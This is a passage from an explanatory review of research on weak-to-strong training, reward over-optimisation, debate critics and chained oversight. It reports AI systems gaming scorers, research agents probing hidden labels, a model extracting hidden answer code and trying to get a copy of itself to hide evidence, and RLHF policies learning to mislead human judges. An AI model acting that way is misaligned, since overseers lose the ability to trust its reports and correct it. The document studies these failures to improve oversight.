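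Two theoretical papers support this concern. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its mathematical model, training on weak labels does not converge on the truth as the data grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly never disagrees with it, so the theorem guarantees it no gain. The paper recommends using a supervisor whose probabilities are reliable and not training the student for too long.

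The experiments may also have been too easy because the students had read human discussions of similar questions on the internet. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. An older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time supervised a student that reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. The student recovered 42% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling, so a model can also generalise from weak labels on a task it has never seen anyone do.

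### Longer answers and unfamiliar preferences

The original language tasks and reward comparisons needed only a single choice. When a task calls for reasoning, it matters whether the student can see how the supervisor reached its answer. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested this on mathematics. On school problems, the supervisor scored 74.8%, the student scored 75.2% and the ceiling was 80.4%, so the student recovered about 7% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. On competition problems, the three scores were 23.8%, 27.2% and 33.2%, and the student recovered about 36% of the gap. When the models gave final answers without written reasoning, the students did worse than their supervisors.

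*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the method to agents that act over several steps, for example in a simulated online shop. The students learned from a weaker agent's attempts, including failed ones, and consistently outperformed it. They achieved at most 39.4% of the gain that training on expert examples would have given them.

A reward model must also work on answers unlike the ones it learned from. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines reward models trained on a weaker model's preferences and warns that their gains on familiar data can disappear when the preferences come from a different source. Reinforcement learning changes the data in this way, because the policy's answers change as it learns.

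### Fixed labels and a judge's score

In all of these experiments, the supervisor finished labelling before the student began to learn. The student copies the supervisor's mistakes because predicting them lets it fit the labels a little better. But training doesn't reward it for finding further mistakes, because nothing it does can change a label.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning writes its own answers, and the judge scores each one. Suppose the judge accepts any wrong answer that ends with a claim to have been checked twice, and 2% of wrong answers happen to end that way. In a fixed dataset with 1,000 wrong answers, the judge would mislabel 20, and a student could still learn from the other 980 what a wrong answer looks like. But a policy that tries the ending once earns a reward, so it uses the ending more often and may end up adding it to every answer. The same judge would then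 accept every wrong answer.

A high recovered share therefore shows that a reward model is accurate on a fixed test, but not that a policy can safely train against it. Burns and colleagues did not study the reinforcement learning step, where over-optimisation occurs, and listed it among the open questions.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning with stored answers, in which the policy searches for high rewards but has no judge to persuade. *SwS* (2025) had a generally weaker model write reference answers to new mathematics problems, then rewarded a stronger model for matching them. The stronger model improved further. It rarely shared its teacher's mistakes, so filtering problems by how often it reached the reference answer limited the harm from wrong reference answers. Both models had seven billion parameters, and the teacher specialised in mathematics, so the capability gap was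 small.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied rewards that were scarce, noisy or based on a substitute for correctness. Whether a model learned something general depended mainly on its state before reinforcement learning began. Some models memorised answers. They quickly reached the highest reward they would get, but their reasoning did not support their correct answers. More reinforcement learning was unlikely to help these models, but training them on written-out reasoning beforehand did.

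### Adding a critic to the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens when a policy trains against a weaker judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training, read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

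With the judge alone, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge also became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, because the policy had learned to write incorrect solutions that the judge accepted.

In the other version, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. If the solution earned a reward of $r$, the critic earned $1-r$. These were the highest accuracies on problems held back from training:

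| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Policy trained on the judge's verdicts | 72.6% |
| Policy trained with the critic | 74.7% |
| Policy trained on the correct answers | 77.3% |

If the judge's own score is taken as the supervisor's, the policy recovered 56% of the gap when trained without the critic and about 76% when trained with it. Kenton and colleagues report 45% for the critic because they measure from the policy trained without one. The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, but they consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, developers would not know when to stop training, and the policy trained without a critic would keep getting worse.

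The critic could deceive the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, including those the policy had solved correctly, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left too little room for a clear argument. They think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. They also used a learning rate four times lower with the critic to keep training stable, which may account for some of the difference. In similar work they cite by Wells and colleagues (2026), the policy's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

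Critics don't help every judge, even before any training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. They scored each judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect answers. Compared with letting the stronger model defend its own answer, adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

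Where critics helped, judges mainly accepted fewer wrong answers. This improves training more than rejecting fewer correct answers would, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy a mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) replaces the weak model's verdict with comments. The strong model writes several answers, and the weak model comments on each. A frozen copy of the strong model then reads the comments, and the strong model is trained to behave like this copy without seeing the comments itself. The weak model doesn't have to be able to answer the question, as long as its comments are useful and don't mislead. Since the weak model gives no score, the strong model gets no reward for writing answers that look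 good to it. But a misleading comment still affects training if the frozen copy follows it.

### AI agents that search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a large improvement on the kind of task where the 2023 students had done worst, predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike (by then at Anthropic), gave the problem of weak-to-strong training to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion.

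Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. One of these methods trained the student to write critiques for the supervisor, much as an assistant does in recursive reward modelling. The agents then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

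Many of the agents' methods use the student's knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One, which recovered 75%, checks how well each label fits the way the student internally groups similar examples, then trains on the half that fit best. Another, which recovered 93%, looks inside the student for a signal that behaves like truth and gives more weight to labels that agree with it. This method then adjusts the student to prefer the same answer regardless of which of the two comes first.

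The 97% probably overstates what the method can do, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time. Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. The second method tested recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at code. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, where it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

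The search needed correct answers, which were hidden from the agents, to calculate the score. Nobody has such answers for the tasks that most need weak supervision, so the methods would have to transfer from tasks with known answers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) has since applied similar agents to ten problems, including deception and flattery, where results can also be measured.

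The agents also exploited the scoring, although it relied on correct answers instead of a weak judge's opinion. In mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some found the correct label for a test question by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. They had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they changed the system to prevent these, the agents found others.

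## Policies trained against weaker reward models and time-limited human judges

Anthropic's research agents found flaws in their scoring by trial and error. Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way automatically, and a reward model that never changes gives it a fixed target. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a graph from Atari experiments that Leike and several others published in 2018. The researchers took a fully trained reward model from their best run, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed.

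The agent found ways of playing that the reward model wrongly scored highly, without altering the reward model itself. Leike and colleagues called this reward gaming and thought it was possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the feedback, the program or the computer memory that determines its reward. For example, a flaw in Super Mario World lets players run any code they like from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. A more accurate reward model would in principle prevent gaming, but tampering may call for more secure software and hardware.

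### Two curves

An Atari game keeps its own score, so the researchers could see the collapse. Observing one takes much more work when the standard is human preference, because somebody has to collect thousands of new judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model and treating the answers it scored higher as truly better. This model had six billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of these labels, with sizes ranging from three million to three billion parameters.

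The researchers then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over the optimised policy's answers, where $p$ is the optimised policy's probability of giving an answer and $q$ is the starting policy's. It is 0 if the policy has not changed. If the optimised policy gives only answers from a set that the starting policy would produce once in 1,000 attempts, and keeps their relative proportions the same, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9.

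Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the divergence. With the starting policy's score set to 0, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy truly improves as it starts to move, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly further movement cancels that improvement. The researchers fitted both to the data separately for each method.

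With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first curve is $d(1 - 0.1d)$. Its slope is $1 - 0.2d$, so the true score peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, then falls back to its starting value of zero at $d = 10$. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who sees only that score would think the policy was still improving.

The same values would put the peak of the reinforcement learning curve above $d = 8{,}000$, so the numbers for one method can't be used for the other. With $\beta = 0.4$, the second curve peaks at about $d = 4.5$ and returns to zero at about 12.2. The table compares the shapes of the two invented curves:

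| Distance $d$ | Best of $n$ ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$) | Reinforcement learning ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

Best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which the gain peaks, whatever the values of the coefficients. Reinforcement learning declines more gently, losing its whole gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak.

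For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, where $d$ is about 2.4, then checked that it predicted the results for up to 60,000, where $d$ is about 3.2. Reaching $d = 5$ this way would take almost 200 billion answers. The declines they saw came much sooner than in the invented example.

### Why the true score falls

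Random errors in the proxy would make its scores too optimistic, but they would not normally make the policy worse. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise accounts for a quarter of the variance in proxy scores. Answers that the proxy scores 2 points above average will then have gold scores 1.5 points above average, on average. Choosing answers with even higher proxy scores will still raise the gold score on average, but by less than the proxy score rises.

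Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must have contributed. They think the main cause was that optimisation produced answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. This does little harm until the policy writes answers far longer than any in that data, when extra length no longer improves them. In this explanation, noise lowers $\alpha$, while unfamiliar answers are mostly responsible for $\beta$.

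The policies could not deliberately manipulate a reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

### Larger models and more comparisons

Larger reward models gave better results. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the invented example, a modest fall in $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from $d = 4.5$ to about 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

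Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. This is surprising, because a more capable policy would be expected to find a proxy's flaws sooner. The larger policy gained less from the training because it started out better. These results are mildly encouraging for anyone who has to train a strong policy against a weak judge, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and neither policy was capable of planning to deceive the proxy.

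More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times did not improve them. The researchers found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depended on the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the highest true score a policy can reach. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers and noted the peak gold score. With $M$ for the number of comparisons, the peak closely followed

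$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. This is very slow growth. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root rises from 2.53 to 3.55. By the same formula, an equal gain beyond that would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\log M$ without the square root fits almost equally well and would require 150 million. Both figures go far beyond the data, but neither suggests that a developer could buy safety from over-optimisation with more labels of the same kind.

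Aouad and colleagues also derived a theoretical limit on the improvement from a simple model in which answers have independent, normally distributed true scores. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of these scores, $K$ the KL divergence that developers allow, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average improvement is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

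The term with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of a number of random draws improves slowly as the number grows. With 10,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, that term is $\ln 201$, or 5.3, so allowing a divergence greater than 5.3 doesn't raise the limit of about 3.3 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to 3.9 standard deviations, and developers need to allow a divergence of 7.6 to reach it. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Allowing more only lets the policy exploit the proxy further.

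The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. They did not test it with human preferences or with a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and similar methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these results too. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so an obvious flaw such as a preference for long answers was not the whole cause.

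### Judges with three minutes

In all these experiments, a model supplied the true score. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can also make people worse at judging. They gave people two kinds of work to judge:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage, but had only three minutes. An average passage had about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read.
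- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience of programming had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

The researchers knew the correct answers. They trained the reading model against two reward models. One was trained on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The other was trained specifically for the task, on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

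The judges approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, but that work was correct barely more often. The table gives percentages before and after training. "Wrong work accepted" counts only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' mistakes | Wrong work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
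| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Judges of the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain this. The judges earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the trained model.

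The reading model's arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent and seemed better supported. Wrong programs had become harder to read but passed the simple tests that judges tended to write. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness rose and the judges accepted far fewer wrong answers and programs than after the original training. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

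The team also tried detecting untrustworthy output automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, and probes had detected its bad programs almost perfectly. On the models in this study, a similar probe did little better than chance, even after the team tried to improve it. A detector that catches deliberately planted misbehaviour may therefore miss misbehaviour that arises by accident.

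### What the training left out

Wen and colleagues presented their results as a natural consequence of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that flaws in the training set-up had probably caused much of the effect. On the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. The policy received only a short excerpt from the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of these excerpts contained too little information to answer the question.

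Under these conditions the policy could seldom learn the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it. Training could still make the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the whole passage available to both models, a newer policy model, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage made most of the difference. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose in that run, so the original decline must also have depended on the older model or the way it answered.

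Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they re-ran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions and some correct solutions exceeded the policy's length limit. The limit might encourage dense programs that are hard to check, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect in that task. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original study shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

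*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because a person with little time can't check a long text for every answer. They also say that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

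The first defence is reasonable for some kinds of oversight, since many evaluators see only part of what they judge. But it means the experiment tested judges without access to the evidence, which the paper did not state. Cutting the policy's own text is harder to justify, because a policy more capable than its judge usually has more information about the task, and this one often had too little to answer at all. The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model's work after it has trained on a poor reward. They are weaker evidence of what happens when the policy has the right answer and would be rewarded for giving it.

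The 2026 debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues partly fill this gap. The policy could solve most of the problems, and the judge, a language model, read each solution in full. Without a critic, the policy's accuracy still eventually declined. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even when the judge sees everything, if the judge can't follow all of it.

### One model, three scores

An evaluator can also lose track of how capable a policy is after its training has ended. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. It defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a fault in the test or using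 a method the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

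METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Each rule has a defect. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all three rules.

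METR therefore concluded from other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark results supplied by OpenAI, that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, so the figures depend on both the model and the test.

### What the remedies achieve

Developers can keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest behaviour, as in the 2017 experiments. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round yields $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$, and all the rounds together yield

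$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

The last term is the gain from retraining. In the invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, at a distance of 12.2, a policy trained against a single reward model is no better than when it started. Four rounds over the same distance would improve it by about 6.8, almost four times the best result with one reward model. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail if the rounds become too short.

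Retraining corrects differences between the reward model and the people who label its data, but not errors in the labels. After the policy was trained with the general reward model, the judges in the reading study accepted 70% of the wrong answers in the comparison. Fresh labels from the same judges under the same time limit would train a new reward model to rate most of those answers as good. Gao and colleagues deliberately left this problem out by treating the gold model as the truth, and describe recursive reward modelling as one approach to it.

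An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Developers can reward the policy according to the lowest score, or reduce the reward when the scores disagree. If each of three models wrongly accepted 10% of bad answers, and their mistakes were independent, all three would accept only 0.1%. But models trained on the same mistaken labels tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure could stay near 10%. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and others, whom they cite, conclude in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

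Stopping early is easy and would avoid the decline altogether, but Gao and colleagues could find the peak only because they had the gold score. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't solve this problem. In their experiments, the penalty made training settle sooner, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without it. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Aouad's formula gives some guidance on how the limit should change as the data grow, but a developer would still have to find its starting value by testing against something more reliable than the proxy.

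Giving the judges more time might help, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the judges' ability. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and the policy still became more misleading. This is weak evidence about the value of time, because the reward model wasn't given the passage and so couldn't learn how those people had used it.

There is more evidence for giving judges help or better information. Model-written critiques helped labellers find flaws that people had planted in summaries. In Kenton's experiment, a critic kept the policy's accuracy close to its peak. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies of such assistance have tested it on errors subtle enough to mislead. In the repeat of the reading experiment, where the policy and the reward model could both read the passage, rewarding better answers did lead to more correct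 ones, without any change in how long people spent judging.

Developers could also penalise every cheat they catch, but this may teach a policy to hide its cheating, as happened with the loan summaries. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, partly because OpenAI had avoided training on the model's written reasoning. Such training might have taught the model to conceal its intentions. But OpenAI had also reported that the model had sometimes tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR might become more worried if a future model appeared much better behaved, because that model could have learned to evade detection. METR says that ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

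## Chains of evaluators: when many small steps beat one large one

When a judge is too weak for the policy it judges, developers could put intermediate judges between them. In recursive reward modelling, each trained agent helps a person judge a slightly more capable one, so the capability gap at each step can stay small. But each extra step can also introduce new errors, and in 2018 Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

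Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated how likely such a chain is to succeed. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They wanted a number for AI oversight comparable to the numerical risk limits that regulators already set for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

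### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the overseen system wins. Each language model has two Elo ratings per game, one for each role, much as a tennis player could have separate ratings for serving and returning. If the overseen system's rating is higher by some gap, the overseer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\text{gap}/400}}$$

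This is the logistic formula used in reward modelling, on a different scale. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11, and one rated 800 points lower wins one in 101.

As a measure of general capability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena. They expected a model's rating in a game, $E$, to depend on its general rating, $g$, as follows:

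$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below a general rating of $g_1$, the model is too weak to play the game at all. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general rating adds $\alpha$ points to its rating in the game. Above $g_2$, it plays as well as anyone can, as most adults do at noughts and crosses. Language models followed this pattern in a simple counting game, where their ratings levelled off once they had found the winning strategy.

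The researchers then ran four games that resemble oversight more closely, using 14 language models. The table's last column gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against a system whose general rating is 400 points higher, with the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden opponent in a group | Both roles improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
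| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Only the overseer improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault hidden in a program | Both roles improve, the overseen system faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Mainly the overseer improves | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is the highest figure, but it is hardly better than chance because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Guessing almost never wins the other games. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but a working backdoor was no more likely to escape detection, so the code result is less alarming than it looks. An online summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, adds that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

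All these estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The weakest model had a general rating of 1,103 and the strongest 1,377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The estimates also assume that performance in neither role reaches a ceiling. The models played the deceptive role because they were prompted to, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a system that training has made deceptive.

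### Choosing the number of steps

Suppose developers divide a total gap in general capability, $G$, into $n$ equal steps. Let $A$ be the overseer's advantage, the number of points by which a model's rating as overseer exceeds its rating as the overseen system. If both ratings rise point for point with general capability, the gap at each step is $G/n - A$. Every step has to succeed, because a system that defeats its overseer would go on to oversee the next one. If the steps are independent, the chain succeeds with probability

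$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(G/n - A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

This is the formula of Engels and colleagues with the terms rearranged. The figures below are arithmetic based on it, not measurements from their games, for a total gap of 800 points:

| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 200 points | 3.1% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
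| 400 points | 9.1% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

If the overseer has no advantage, four steps of 200 points are less likely to succeed than one step of 800. Each small step succeeds 24% of the time, far more often than the single large one, but all four succeed only 0.3% of the time. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage at every step, it wins each step 76% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time.

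A little algebra shows why dividing the gap can't help an overseer without an advantage. Let $q$ be the odds against the overseer at each of $n$ equal steps. The odds against it in a single step over the whole gap are then $q^n$, so the two chances of success are

$$\frac{1}{(1+q)^n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{1+q^n}$$

Multiplying out $(1+q)^n$ gives $1 + q^n$ plus other positive terms, so the chain always has the lower chance. Engels and colleagues reach the same result by a different method, and also find that a single step appears best whenever the game favours the overseen system.

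An overseer with an advantage can still use too many steps. With an advantage of 400 points, it loses one game in 11 even to a system no more capable than itself, and that risk recurs at every step. Twenty steps would bring the chance of success back to about 9%. When the advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches

$$n^* = \frac{G \ln 10}{400}$$

or about one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 800, that is between four and five.

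Recursive reward modelling assumes that evaluating is easier than producing, and the advantage measures how much easier. The method needs this advantage at every level, but it may not be constant. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer's rating rises faster than the overseen system's, so the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the overseer starts with an advantage and loses it as both sides become more capable. Two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and a single step is best for larger ones, though its chance of success is poor.

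Engels and colleagues measured single steps and calculated the chains from them. Wen and colleagues came closer to a real chain when they asked people to judge critiques of critiques, but the models that wrote the material did not change between levels. Kenton's debate experiment trained a policy on a judge's decisions with a critic's help, but the trained policy did not help judge a stronger one. A test of the whole proposal would have to repeat the training several times and measure how much of the original standard remains.

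### Mistakes that later steps can correct

In the formula, one failure ruins the chain. That assumption is reasonable if the overseen system is trying to defeat oversight, but a later step may correct an honest mistake. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) analyses chains in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. If no agent compensates for an earlier error, the result is wrong whenever any agent errs. With independent errors and a 5% error rate per agent, a chain of 20 agents would be wrong 64% of the time. According to the paper, this is only an upper limit if later agents can partly compensate.

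Even moderate compensation can make a large difference. Suppose each step spoils sound work with probability $e$ and repairs faulty work with probability $c$. If $x_k$ is the share of work that is faulty after step $k$, then

$$x_k = (1-c)\,x_{k-1} + e\,(1 - x_{k-1})$$

and the share settles at $e/(e+c)$. If each step spoils 5% of sound work and repairs half of the faulty work, about 9% is faulty in the long run, however long the chain. If each step repairs only 5%, half of the work ends up faulty. These probabilities are invented, but they make the 2018 question more precise. Errors stop accumulating if each step repairs faults often enough to offset the new ones it introduces.

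Repairing a mistake requires evidence from outside the step that went wrong, and the labellers of the book summaries had no such evidence. A mistake in an agent's training is even harder to repair than a mistake in one piece of its work. An agent that has learned to overlook a certain kind of flaw will overlook it in everything the next agent produces, and the next agent may learn that the flaw is acceptable. The user would have to check some of the work herself or consult a system outside the chain to discover this.

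Assuming that steps succeed or fail independently can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose four steps each succeed 76% of the time, but all depend on the same fact, such as whether the user's original instructions were clear. If the steps therefore succeed or fail together, the chain succeeds 76% of the time instead of 33%. Dependence within a step is harmful when it lowers that step's chance of success, because the overseer shares a blind spot with the system it is judging or with the other overseers consulted to catch its mistakes.

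### Judges that make the same mistakes

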